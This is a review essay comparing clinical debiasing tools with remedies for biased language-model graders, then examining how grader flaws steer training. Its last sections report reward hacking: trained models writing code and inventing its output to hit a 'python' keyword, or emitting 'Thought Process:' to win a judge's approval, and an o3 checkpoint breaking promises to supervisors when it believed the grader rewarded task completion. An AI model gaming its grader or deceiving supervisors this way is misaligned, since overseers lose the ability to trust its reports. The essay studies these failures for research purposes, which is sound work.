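About three quarters of the 300 recruits dropped out or gave unusable answers, leaving 76 participants instead of the planned 168. People who finish ten cases in an anonymous online test may be more patient than most, so a tool that encourages care may have had less to correct. Some cases also left almost no room for a difference. For example, only one participant in the trial solved the case about base rates.

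The tool may not even have slowed people down. The intervention group took about 25 minutes in total and the control group about 23, a difference that could easily be due to chance, even though only the intervention group had checklists to complete. The software could require a response to each prompt but couldn't ensure that participants thought about it, and O'Sullivan and Schofield wonder whether they just clicked through.

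Hartigan and colleagues describe several other trials with null results. Sherbino and colleagues trained medical students in cognitive forcing strategies and found no reduction in errors on computer-based cases. Norman and colleagues encouraged residents (doctors in specialist training) to slow down, and the residents spent longer on the cases but were no more accurate. A tool for spotting biases while reading electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) had no overall effect on errors by residents and cardiology fellows.

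Hartigan and colleagues also cite an exception, a randomized trial by Jenkins in which mental health professionals diagnosed bipolar disorder in children more accurately after learning about cognitive errors and ways to counter them. *10 tips for clinical educators in designing and delivering learning experiences*, a 2026 teaching guide, reports another, in which final-year students who had learned about biases did better on five cases than a control group. Both studies used cases written to trigger particular biases, so the benefit may be smaller with ordinary patients. The student study was also a quasi-experiment, so its groups may have differed from the start.

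### A prompt compared with a list of diagnoses

Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021), in *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, tested a general prompt and a content checklist in the same experiment. Ninety fourth-year medical students in Berlin each diagnosed six simulated patients with breathlessness, choosing from 30 tests on a screen.

The researchers randomly assigned the students to groups. A control group gave only a final diagnosis. A second group was prompted to write down every diagnosis they considered and then rank them. The remaining students received the same prompt and a list of 17 possible diagnoses. For each of these students, the list contained the right diagnosis in three cases and lacked it in the other three. They knew the list might be incomplete.

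| | Control | Prompt | Prompt and list without the right diagnosis | Prompt and list with the right diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the final diagnosis | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| Share of students' own lists that included the right diagnosis | – | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| Tests requested | 24.1 | 22.0 | 23.4 | 23.1 |
| Time per case (minutes:seconds) | 2:59 | 3:28 | 4:20 | 3:52 |
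| Confidence, from 10 to 100 | 59 | 65 | 68 | 73 |

Only the list that included the right diagnosis clearly improved accuracy. Adjusted for case difficulty, the interval for the prompt's effect runs from a loss of 5 percentage points to a gain of 14. For the list without the right diagnosis, it runs from a loss of 15 points to a gain of 9, so the experiment does not establish that an incomplete list lowers accuracy.

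The prompt may have failed because it did not make students consider more diagnoses. They listed about four per case, roughly as many as participants in earlier studies considered without a prompt.

The list, by contrast, showed the right diagnosis to students who might not have thought of it. With the prompt alone, students wrote down the right diagnosis in 69% of cases and chose it in 53%. If they never chose a diagnosis they had not written down, they chose about three quarters of the right diagnoses they had thought of. At that rate, raising the share of cases in which they thought of the right diagnosis from 69% to 89% would by itself bring accuracy to about 68%, most of the way to the observed 75%. This fits the argument that students' errors often come from gaps in knowledge, as Braun and colleagues found with similar cases.

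Neither the prompt nor the lists changed how many tests students requested or how relevant those tests were. But even the control group requested about 24 of the 30 available tests per case, so the students needed little encouragement to search. A checklist might have more effect on doctors who order too few tests, but this experiment could not show that.

#### How complete a list has to be

Kämmer and colleagues question the overall benefit of such lists because no list can include every relevant diagnosis. Their own averages suggest that a list can omit a great deal and still help. If it contains the right diagnosis in a fraction p of cases, expected accuracy is

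0.75p + 0.43(1 − p)

This equals the control group's 0.49 when p is about 0.19, so on these figures a list would improve average accuracy if it contained the right diagnosis in more than about one case in five. The true threshold could be considerably higher, because the estimate of harm from an incomplete list is very imprecise.

An average also doesn't show which patients benefit. A list of common causes would help patients with common diseases, and any harm would fall on patients with rare diseases, which doctors are already more likely to miss.

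Other studies suggest that the quality of the content matters. Kämmer and colleagues cite research in which correct computer advice helped doctors read electrocardiograms, while wrong advice may have lowered their accuracy. They also cite a 2013 trial by Shimizu, Matsumoto and Tokuda in which a list of diagnoses improved accuracy on difficult cases, but a general debiasing checklist showed no substantial benefit.

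Timing may matter too. According to Kämmer and colleagues, earlier research suggests that considering alternative diagnoses improves accuracy only if doctors do it early. The SLOW checklist appeared after each case, when participants had probably already formed an opinion. In interviews about the same cases, people rarely changed their minds once they had answered.

### Structured reflection and the knowledge it needs

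Structured reflection requires more of doctors than a prompt does, and the evidence for it is better, at least for those with some experience. Hartigan and colleagues describe a study by Mamede and colleagues in which deliberate analysis made residents more accurate on complex cases but students less accurate. In a second study by Mamede, reflection counteracted residents' errors from availability bias.

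The difference between residents and students makes sense if reflection depends on knowledge, because only someone who knows what a disease usually looks like can list the expected findings that are absent. Hartigan and colleagues suggest this explanation but note that the residents may simply have benefited from more time. The trials that encouraged doctors to slow down are some evidence against the second explanation, because extra time alone did not improve accuracy.

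The results for reflection are mixed, however. *Dual-process cognitive interventions to enhance diagnostic reasoning* (Lambe, O'Reilly, Kelly and colleagues, 2016) reviewed earlier studies and concluded that guided reflection and cognitive forcing consistently helped. Two years later, Lambe, Kelly and Hevey published a trial in which guided reflection had no effect on medical students' accuracy. *Educational strategies in the health professions to mitigate cognitive and implicit bias*, a 2023 review, describes an experiment on dengue fever in which reflection did not always correct residents' errors from availability bias.

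A remedy may also have to match the error. Martínez and Martínez propose that doctors counter anchoring by generating alternatives before they commit to a diagnosis, and counter confirmation bias by looking for evidence against their leading diagnosis. If they are right, a trial that gives everyone the same tool could produce an average result that combines a benefit for some errors with no effect on others. Their paper is an opinion piece and does not test the proposal.

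In a study of actual care, Hartigan and colleagues report that hospital doctors who used a guided reflection tool to review readmitted patients changed how they planned discharges, and that readmissions within 30 days fell and stayed lower. The result is encouraging, but it concerns discharge planning, not diagnosis.

### The average effect

*Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (Staal et al., 2022) pooled 29 controlled experiments involving 2,732 participants. The results varied widely, and much of the variation came from three studies in which participants had trained with the tool beforehand. Without those three, the reasoning tools improved diagnostic accuracy by an average of 0.20 standard deviations (95% interval 0.10 to 0.29). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person using a tool would do better than about 58% of people working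 without one.

An effect this small is compatible with many of the null results. In the SLOW trial, it would be a gain of about 0.3 cases in ten, judging by the spread of scores implied by the confidence interval, which includes a gain of that size. A trial would need roughly 400 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The SLOW trial analyzed 37 per group, and Kämmer and colleagues had about 30. General reminders may therefore have a small benefit that the individual trials could not detect.

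Staal and colleagues found no factor that predicted a larger improvement. The pooled data therefore do not show that content checklists work better than other tools, although comparing subgroups within a set of 26 studies can easily miss real differences. The evidence for specific content comes mainly from experiments that tested both approaches directly. In Kämmer and colleagues' experiment, the gap between the prompt alone and the prompt with a helpful list was 22 points, too large to dismiss as noise. But the researchers made sure the list contained the answer, which nobody can do in a clinic.

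Recent reviews do not provide a better estimate for clinicians. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covered 54 randomized trials with 10,941 participants, but they tested debiasing training for students in educational settings, not diagnostic tools for doctors. *Cognitive Biases and Heuristics in Surgical Settings*, a 2025 review, found only two studies on debiasing strategies and rated the evidence as low quality.

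### Feeling more careful

People often like these tools even when the tools don't make them more accurate. Alongside their trial, O'Sullivan and Schofield interviewed 20 doctors and students, who thought aloud as they solved the cases. Most used SLOW and felt it made them more thoughtful and accurate. The researchers also thought the tool led to safer plans for the patient, even when the initial diagnosis was no better. The trial counted only correct answers, so it could have missed such a benefit. But the interviewers knew who was using the tool, and O'Sullivan and Schofield acknowledge that confirmation bias could lead them to explain away the trial's result.

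In Kämmer and colleagues' experiment, students whose list lacked the right diagnosis were about 9 points more confident than the control group, although they were right slightly less often. Doctors need to be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. In the control group, confidence averaged about 11 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Among students whose list contained the right diagnosis, this gap was only 3 points. The lists may not have caused these differences between groups, which were not statistically significant and were based on only six cases per student.

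Surveys after training can give an even more favorable impression. In *The Misdiagnosis Tracker* (2025), students who had analyzed 20 diagnostic errors rated their confidence in recognizing cognitive bias at 4.5, up from 2.9 before the course. Across all the survey's questions, the improvements exceeded two standard deviations, more than ten times the average effect on accuracy that Staal and colleagues found. But the survey measured the students' ratings of themselves rather than their diagnostic accuracy, and a course that teaches the names of biases could raise those ratings without improving their diagnoses.

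*Cognitive Errors and Debiasing* (Ginsburg, 2025) describes the research on bias training as mixed but tending to show a benefit across a variety of outcome measures. That overall judgment is hard to interpret because a better score on a test of knowledge about biases is weaker evidence that training works than a drop in wrong diagnoses. Hartigan and colleagues cite a workshop after which emergency physicians rated themselves better at identifying biases. But they also cite a program for family medicine residents that did not improve the residents' ability to recognize their own risk of bias with real patients.

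*Two decades of diagnostic safety research*, a 2025 review, notes that researchers have studied clinicians' reasoning mainly in experiments and simulations. It recommends testing ideas in real clinics and giving clinicians systematic feedback on their diagnoses. With such feedback, doctors who felt more careful after using a checklist could find out whether their diagnoses were also more accurate.

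## Checklists, forced correction and required citations in model graders

In the clinical trials, general reminders to think again had at most a small effect, while a list that contained the right diagnosis helped a lot. Developers have tried similar remedies on model graders, where the steps are easier to enforce. A program can reject a verdict that lacks a required citation, but nobody can check whether a doctor really considered a second diagnosis.

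### Correcting the answers before comparing them

Zou and colleagues designed a remedy for vision judges that prefer the fuller answer to the correct one. Their procedure, BIRCH, makes the judge correct both answers before it chooses between them. In their illustration, one of two answers about a picture of an aircraft calls it a Boeing 747, which the image does not establish. The judge then works through three steps:

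1. It checks each answer against the image and rewrites whatever the image does not support. "Boeing 747" becomes "a commercial airliner", with a note that the exact model cannot be confirmed. Supported details stay in.
2. It merges the two corrected answers into a single text, called the anchor. Where both answers make the same point, it keeps the more accurate and detailed version.
3. It compares the two original answers with the anchor, with the image still available, and picks the better one.

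By the third step, the judge has a written statement that conflicts with "Boeing 747", so it can find the error by comparing two texts. The anchor also contains the valid details from both answers, so the judge has no reason to penalize an answer for including them.

The table shows GPT-4o's results on the main benchmark under plain judging, BIRCH, and a simpler procedure that uses the judge's own answer to the question as the reference. The first four rows come from Zou and colleagues, and the last is derived from their figures.

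| | Plain judging | Own answer as reference | BIRCH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy (%) | 66.5 | 65.1 | 75.8 |
| Accuracy when the fuller answer is better (%) | 85.3 | 80.7 | 90.1 |
| Accuracy when the fuller answer is worse (%) | 26.3 | 31.8 | 45.3 |
| Informativeness bias (points) | 59.0 | 48.9 | 44.8 |
| How much more often the judge picks the fuller answer when it is better than when it is worse (points) | 11.6 | 12.5 | 35.4 |

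BIRCH improved accuracy for all eight judges on both benchmarks, by 2.6 to 9.8 points. It needs one extra model call, because the judge corrects and merges the answers in a single pass. For one open model, the extra call raised the time per pair from 3.9 to 7.5 seconds.

### Why the judge's own answer was a poor reference

The judges in the park and laptop examples answered correctly when asked directly, so having the judge answer the question before grading seems a natural remedy. It worked in the park example. The judge stated that no sign gave the park's name and, using that statement as a reference, rejected the invented name.

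But a short answer leaves out many true details. When asked what some red street signs meant, GPT-4o answered that they prohibited entry. It then marked down the better candidate for mentioning that the signs stood at the start of the street, a correct detail that its own answer left out. The judge's answer can also be wrong. Given a map with Australia and New Zealand highlighted, Llama-3.2-Vision named only New Zealand, then rejected the candidate that mentioned Australia.

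These mistakes outweighed the benefit because they affected a larger group of pairs. GPT-4o gained 5.5 points on the 32% of pairs where the fuller answer was worse, which added about 1.8 points to its overall accuracy. It lost 4.6 points on the other 68%, which subtracted about 3.1 points.

In the last row of the table, GPT-4o picked the fuller answer less often in both kinds of pair but became hardly any better at telling the two kinds apart. Its informativeness bias still fell by 10 points, because that measure falls whenever a judge picks fuller answers less often, even indiscriminately. BIRCH improved the judge's ability to tell the two kinds apart, which is stronger evidence that it helped.

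The own-answer method lowered accuracy for five of the eight judges on the main benchmark but raised it by about 1.5 points for both Gemini models. On the second benchmark, it lowered accuracy for only two judges.

### What BIRCH leaves unsolved

With BIRCH, GPT-4o still chose the wrong answer in more than half of the pairs where the fuller answer was worse. Zou and colleagues describe two ways this happens.

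Sometimes the judge does not correct the error. In one case, a chart showed that a TikTok star had 5,200 million likes, but the longer candidate answer gave the figure as 5.2 million. GPT-4o copied the wrong figure into the anchor and then chose the answer that matched it. The prompt for the final step describes the anchor as "reliable and accurate", so the judge has more reason to trust any error left in it.

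In other cases the anchor is right and the judge disregards it. One question asked what filled a balloon. The anchor was gas, probably helium, and one candidate answer was a light gas. GPT-4o chose the other answer because it was more detailed, though it described the balloon at length without saying what was in it.

The first of these failures comes from building the reference from the candidate answers, which gives it good coverage but lets their errors into it. Feng and colleagues' grader avoids this by using only the question to look up facts, but it may find nothing about a detail that only the answer mentions.

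Zou and colleagues checked the anchors by having GPT-5 score their correctness. Anchors written by Gemini-2.5-Flash averaged 4.4, compared with 3.1 and 3.2 for the two original answers. But GPT-5 is also a model grader, so the same preference for detail could have raised the anchors' scores. An anchor that combines the details of two answers is likely to be more detailed than either.

The experiments also do not show how much of the improvement came from the image. A model could change "Boeing 747" to "a commercial airliner" without looking, because specific claims are more often wrong. Running the correction step without the image would measure the effect of this caution, but Zou and colleagues did not include that control. They did test a version in which the judge captioned the image first. This changed GPT-4o's accuracy by less than a point, so describing the image was not enough by itself.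 The caption for the park photograph, for example, did not mention whether a name was visible.

### Numbered sentences and required citations

BIRCH produces a new text for the judge to consult, while Kumar and colleagues tested whether changing the form of the existing source would help. Gemini 2.5 Flash looked for errors in 166 answers from RAGTruth. In every condition it received the question and a list of requirements that defined what counted as an error, and only the presentation of the source changed.

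| Form of the source | Marked errors found | False complaints per error-free answer |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | 92.7% | 3.36 |
| Numbered sentences, with a citation required for each complaint | about 92.2% | 2.88 |
| Only the three sentences nearest each claim | 90.8% | 3.73 |
| A graph linking claims to evidence, written out as text | 97.9% | about 18 |

The citation requirement removed about one in seven false complaints, and the judge still found almost as many errors. The researchers introduced the numbering and the requirement together, so the experiment cannot show which of them helped. They also ran each version only once, with one judge.

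When the judge saw only the three nearest sentences, on average 11% of the source, it kept 98% of its recall, the share of marked errors it finds. False complaints rose slightly, so the test still missed the target Kumar and colleagues had set in advance. When they instead removed only those sentences, false complaints nearly tripled. A grader may therefore need only a small part of a long source, if something else finds the right part. Placing the source among up to ten irrelevant documents lowered recall by 2 to 5 points.

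On the same answers, Kumar and colleagues tested graders with every combination of the question, the source and the requirement list, and calculated the average contribution of each. Providing the source raised the error detection rate by 32 percentage points. Providing the list reduced false complaints the most, by about 3.6 per error-free answer. Showing the question improved neither measure. They ran this analysis after a planned one, which also varied the type of grader, failed to match their prediction, so it deserves less weight than a confirmed prediction would.

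The result makes sense because a list of requirements identifies which faults are worth reporting but provides no evidence about whether a claim is true. A longer list can even lead the grader to report more faults. On a benchmark of detailed writing instructions, a taxonomy of 25 requirement types increased the share of violations the grader caught by 7.7 percentage points, but increased its false alarm rate by 19 points.

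Kumar and colleagues also made the judge restate the source in its own words before grading summaries of long documents. Accuracy fell from 0.700 to 0.665. The restatements were mostly faithful, so omissions may have caused the drop. Restating the grading instructions instead, at similar length, lowered accuracy even more, which suggests that adding a long preliminary task caused some of the drop.

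### When a correct reference makes a judge worse

A judge can also misuse a human-written reference. Kumar and colleagues had a judge check news summaries sentence by sentence and gave it the original article, a correct human-written summary, both, or neither.

| What the judge saw besides the summary | Balanced accuracy | Share of its complaints that were right | Correct sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
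| Nothing | 0.565 | 54% | 80% |
| Reference summary | 0.552 | 54% | 85% |
| Article | 0.769 | 74% | 31% |
| Article and reference summary | 0.618 | 58% | 70% |

Giving the judge the article improved its precision (the share of its complaints that were right), but adding the reference removed 82% of that improvement. With the reference, the judge found slightly more errors, but it also flagged true sentences that the reference did not cover, because two good summaries of one article select different facts. GPT-4o had made the same mistake when it used its own answer as a reference for the street signs. Kumar and colleagues suggest that judges rely more on the reference than on the article because two short texts are easier to compare than a summary and a full article, but did not test this.

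A reference answer helped when a question had only one right answer. On short factual questions, the judge's balanced accuracy was 0.645 with neither the source passage nor the reference answer, 0.852 with the passage and 0.919 with the reference. The last figure somewhat overstates the judge's ability, because a correct answer often repeats the reference. Even so, the judge caught 88% of the wrong answers with the reference and 85% with the passage.

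Both results held up when the researchers repeated them, although each comes from one dataset and one judge. Before putting a reference answer in the prompt, a developer should therefore ask whether a good answer could differ from it.

### Checklists for doubtful cases

Many developers use a model to write a checklist of yes-or-no questions for each task and have the judge answer them before giving a verdict. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) tested this using GPT-4o and seven open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters as judges. GPT-4o also wrote the checklists, in six ways. The judges compared 885 pairs of answers from the LLMBar benchmark and scored 250 single answers from the InFoBench benchmark. Judges without a checklist still had to explain their reasoning before judging, so the experiment tests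 whether a checklist adds anything to ordinary reasoning.

The researchers also tried using checklists selectively. They ran each judge ten times without a checklist and applied one only if the verdicts disagreed enough. Selective use made a statistically significant difference in 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and checklist type in pairwise grading, and in none of the 48 in single-answer scoring.

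Six of the eight judges got their worst pairwise results without a checklist. No method of writing the checklists was best in every case. GPT-4o did best on both tasks with a method that puts the likely answer into the questions, for example by asking whether a response gives Mount Everest's height as 8,849 meters. Like the lists of diagnoses that helped medical students, such a checklist supplies content as well as a reminder. But it is only as reliable as the model that wrote it, and GPT-4o was checking responses against facts it had supplied itself.

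The null result for single-answer scoring may be partly due to the human scores. The experts who scored InFoBench did not agree closely with each other (correlations of 0.35 on the easy tasks and 0.52 on the hard ones), which limits how well any judge could match them. Furuhashi and colleagues also read 102 of the checklist questions that lowered a small judge's agreement with people, and considered more than 85% of them reasonable. A reasonable criterion can lower measured agreement if the human raters did not apply it.

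Selective use relies on disagreement between runs to identify doubtful cases, but a grader with a strong prior can give the same wrong verdict every time, as often happened with randomly swapped references. A trigger based on disagreement would therefore tend to skip the cases that most need a check.

Other checklist results have no baseline to show what the checklist contributed. Zhou and Tan (2026), in *AutoChecklist*, had GPT-5 score 100 pairs of answers with checklists written by GPT-5-mini. The answer that people preferred scored higher in 75 pairs, lower in 10 and the same in 15. When GPT-5-mini contrasted stronger and weaker sample answers before writing the checklists, the preferred answer scored higher in 70 pairs and lower in 16. Both results are well above chance, but GPT-5 did not judge the same pairs without a checklist.

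### RAND's comparison of simple and elaborate graders

Researchers at RAND, a US policy research organization, found little benefit from breaking a rubric into parts. A rubric here is a scoring scale with a description of what earns each score. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, compared five methods:

- a single prompt containing the whole rubric;
- a rubric that a model had rewritten to be clearer and more structured;
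- a separate yes-or-no call for each item that an answer should contain;
- a tree of smaller criteria, with weights for adding up the scores;
- a prompt that software had optimized automatically.

They ran these methods with five models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, on four sets of expert-graded work: 235 school essays, 596 responses to harmful requests, 48 long answers about biology, and records of agents trying to order DNA sequences. The main measure was the average distance between the model's score and the experts' score, adjusted for the length of the scale.

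The single rubric did best overall, with an error 9 to 25 percentage points below that of the baseline graders. The baselines received the same single-rubric prompt but ran on other models, either small open models trained for grading or GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest version of GPT-4.1. The difference is therefore mostly due to the better model rather than the rubric.

Of the five methods compared, the tree of criteria consistently did worse than simpler ones, and Dev and colleagues conclude that additional structure does not necessarily make grading more accurate. Scoring items one at a time had no consistent advantage, though it may help small models or tasks with long lists. The trees may have done worse partly because the researchers tuned their weights on 85 artificial examples. Weights chosen by experts might work better.

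These results agree with those of Furuhashi and colleagues for single-answer scoring. But neither study tested whether structure makes a judge examine evidence it would otherwise neglect. An essay, for instance, contains most of what a grader needs to score its argument, so the grader has little outside the essay to check.

A rubric looks more useful in *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026), which compares nine remedies on five judges. One remedy combined a rubric with step-by-step reasoning, had the judge compare the two answers in both orders, and declared a tie if the verdicts differed. On 400 pairs, it raised agreement with people by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gains for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o were smaller and could be due to chance.

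The rubric was only one part of that package. Step-by-step reasoning alone improved Claude's result by 7.3 points, and changing the order alone improved Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 4.7. Some of the improvement may come from the extra ties, since the human labels also include ties. Two of the rubric's five criteria were completeness and depth of reasoning, which would do little to discourage a judge from preferring the fuller answer.

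### Reconsidering a verdict and considering the opposite one

For a grader, considering the opposite would mean giving a verdict, making the best case for the other verdict, and then deciding again.

*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) comes fairly close. After the judge's first verdict, a critic writes an analysis of how bias may have affected it. The critic is either the judge model or a separate 8-billion-parameter model. The judge then sees its earlier verdict and the analysis and must decide whether the verdict still holds. It is prompted to treat the analysis as a reference and use its own judgment.

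This procedure names a possible bias but doesn't argue for the other answer. A judge could accept that it tends to favor long answers and still have no reason to think the shorter one is right in this case. The final prompt also forbids any explanation and doesn't let the judge say that neither answer is good, so it doesn't ask the judge to look at the evidence again. A critic that pointed to a specific error could prompt the judge to do so.

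Considering both sides may not be enough. The judges in *Cherry-pick Override* often ruled against counterevidence they had listed themselves. GPT-4o sometimes used step-by-step reasoning to dispute the reference it was supposed to grade by.

In a debate, a second model argues the opposing case, so the judge does not have to invent it. The titles of two 2026 papers suggest different conclusions about this method. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* treats debate as a way for weaker models to judge stronger ones, but notes that a judge's preferences for longer answers and for a particular position also matter. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* includes a test in which six models read debates about who committed a crime, under conditions designed to trigger particular biases. The judge in that test sees only the debate, so it cannot check either side's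 claims against other evidence.

None of these studies compares a judge that must argue for the opposite verdict with one that only gets a second attempt, so an improvement could come from the extra attempt rather than the argument. The comparison would also have to count right verdicts that become wrong, since a judge that reversed its verdicts at random would also correct some errors.

### Comparing what the remedies force

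The remedies differ in what a grader must do before its verdict counts. The table pairs each type of remedy with its closest counterpart in the clinical trials.

| What the procedure forces | Results with model graders | Closest clinical result |
|---|---|---|
| Naming a criterion | Checklists helped some pairwise judges but not single-answer scoring; a list of requirements reduced false complaints | Reasoning tools, including general checklists, had a small average benefit |
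| Considering an alternative | No direct test of arguing for the opposite verdict; judges often listed counterevidence and overruled it | The SLOW checklist showed no benefit |
| Producing a correction or citation | BIRCH raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 9.3 points; citations removed about one false complaint in seven | Structured reflection helped residents in some studies, but results were mixed |

The clinical pattern seems to hold partly for model graders. In both fields, a general instruction to be careful helps less than specific content. A forcing procedure can't replace a document the grader never receives, and the largest improvements come from supplying what the evaluator lacked, such as the right diagnosis or the source document.

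A second similarity is that the more able tended to benefit more. Structured reflection helped residents but not students, perhaps because it depends on knowledge. BIRCH likewise improved GPT-4o and Llama-3.2-Vision-90B by 9 to 10 points but the two weakest judges on the main benchmark by only about 3, presumably because a judge that perceives images poorly cannot use them to correct its judgment. Phi-4-Multimodal was an exception, and Zou and colleagues attribute its small gain to its having less bias to remove.

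The evidence on how these remedies compare is much weaker than the evidence on each one alone, because BIRCH, the citation test and the checklist studies used different judges, tasks and measures. A direct test would have the same judges grade the same items under four conditions: a checklist, an argument for the opposite verdict, a required citation and a plain second attempt. Each condition would use a similar amount of computation, and the evidence in each item would determine the verdict, so that a grader could not succeed from its prior. None of the studies described here ran such a test.

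The citation test also applied only to complaints. Kumar and colleagues required a citation for each one, so a judge that found nothing wrong had nothing to cite. That rule can stop a judge from inventing errors, but not from approving an answer because it looks right, as the judges of the park photograph and the unopened Confluence page did. To prevent that, a developer would have to require a citation for each claim the judge accepts. A program could confirm that the cited sentence exists, but someone would still have to check that it supports the claim.

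Kumar and colleagues' non-generative grader gives some idea of the likely drawback. It uses a small model that checks whether one text follows from another, and treats a claim as a defect unless it can link the claim to evidence in the source. On 390 RAGTruth answers, it found 92.7% of the marked errors, against 91.5% for the language model, with a quarter fewer false positives. On summaries that paraphrased their sources, it flagged 92% of the correct ones because it failed to match the evidence when the wording differed. A language model would probably recognize more paraphrases, but these studies did not test one under the same rule.

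## What happens when the verdicts steer training and oversight

A wrong verdict on a benchmark distorts a ranking. When a developer trains a model on the verdicts, or an agent revises its work in response to them, the error also affects the next model or draft. The damage depends on whether the grader's errors are random or biased in one direction.

### Labels that err in one direction

Suppose a developer trains a reward model on GPT-4o's labels for 100 pairs of answers about images, and that the mix of pairs and GPT-4o's accuracy match what Zou and colleagues measured. The more detailed answer is better in 68 pairs, of which GPT-4o mislabels about 10, and worse in the other 32, of which it mislabels about 24. So about 24 of the roughly 34 wrong labels favor the more detailed answer even though it is worse.

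A judge that made the same number of mistakes at random would mislabel only about 11 of the 32 misleading pairs. Correct labels would still outnumber wrong ones, so a reward model could learn the right preference from enough of them. GPT-4o's wrong labels outnumber its right ones in those pairs by almost three to one. Labeling 10,000 pairs instead of 100 would produce about 2,360 wrong labels and 840 right ones among the misleading pairs, making a reward model more likely to learn the wrong preference.

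The usual training loss for reward models gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. Take a reward model that can detect only which answer is fuller, and that adds a fixed bonus b to that answer's score. The loss is lowest when

b = ln( share of labels favoring the fuller answer / share favoring the other )

| Source of the labels | Labels favoring the fuller answer, of 100 | Bonus b |
|---|---|---|
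| Human annotators | 68 | 0.75 |
| A judge with random errors | 56 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 82 | 1.49 |

Random errors shrink the bonus for detail, while GPT-4o's errors double it. A real reward model can learn other features too, so these numbers are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size. They also come from one benchmark and an older judge.

### Why more graders do not remove a shared error

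The standard remedy for a noisy grader is to average several graders. Each grader's error on an item can be written as s + u, where s is shared by all the graders and u is specific to that grader. Averaging over many graders cancels the u terms but leaves s.

If each grader's error has variance v, and any two graders' errors have correlation ρ, then for n graders

variance of the average error = v × [ ρ + (1 − ρ)/n ]

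The sum of the errors has n variance terms of size v and n(n − 1) covariance terms of size ρv, and dividing by n² gives the formula. As n grows, the second term in the brackets vanishes but ρ stays. The panel is therefore worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent graders, a number that cannot exceed 1/ρ.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how much nine models from seven families share errors when judging whether one sentence supports another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Adding more similar judges would never raise that number above about 2.6. The nine models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. In a simulation, independent judges with the same individual error patterns reached about 94%. All nine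 models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap, even when the method could use the correct answers. However, some of the shared errors may reflect a difference of convention. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 annotators as the truth, even for sentences that people read in different ways. On the items that all nine judges got wrong, about half of the mistakes came from labeling too many pairs as contradictions.

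Stronger judges are not more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared banks of judges on 400 pairs from RewardBench. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right more than 90% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Using judges from different companies did not help, since the correlation averaged 0.42 between leading models from different providers and 0.40 between three Gemini models.

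A panel can be accurate even when its effective number of judges is low. The majority of those three judges was right 93.3% of the time, while the majority of ten weaker judges, equivalent to 3.75 independent ones, was right 60.3% of the time with ties counted as errors. Correlation between judges makes their agreement weaker evidence. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' simulated comparisons, a test that treated every vote as independent evidence found one system significantly better, while a test that counted each item once did not.

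### What a model learns from a flawed grader

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a grader rewards some of them, and whatever earned the reward becomes more frequent. The model's behavior therefore determines which of the grader's errors come up. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained small models on arithmetic, using an accurate checker to which they had added errors of their choosing.

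Moderate random errors slowed learning but barely affected final accuracy. A rule that rejected correct answers in one common format had the same effect, because the model stopped using the format. Accepting wrong answers did more harm. In two of the experiments, the checker accepted any answer that contained a particular word. Accuracy leveled off early when the word was "Certainly" and collapsed when it was "python".

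*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for the accurate checker. The effects differed because the model picked up different habits with each word. A model can open a correct solution with "Certainly", so its reasoning stayed mostly sound and it lost only the incentive to improve. To work "python" into its answers, the model wrote code and then made up the code's output. The checker's error rate at the start of training did not predict this collapse in accuracy, because few early answers contained "python".

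Language-model judges have similar weaknesses. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a judge tended to approve anything that opened like reasoning. After a model was trained on the judge's verdicts, 94% of its outputs were the words "Thought Process:". In another study, 5 of 10 training runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted.

Random errors can also do harm. One model scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% after training with clean rewards. A different model collapsed when the rewards were reversed on 30% of questions.

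If a vision judge prefers detail and does not check the image, a model can earn the same reward by inventing details as by adding true ones.

### Models that side with their grader

A grader's habits matter more if the model in training learns to seek the grader's approval for its own sake. This is hard to detect, because a model that seeks approval behaves identically to one that tries to do what its developers intended whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguished the two by changing what a model believed about its grader.

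Researchers fine-tuned two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents. In one set, OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences. Both copies then worked on coding tasks that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The models were checkpoints, or saved versions, from a single training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training.

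| Share of promises broken | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

The late checkpoint mostly did what it believed the grader wanted, whichever side the leadership took. The difference between the two rows grew from 16 to 78 points over the run.

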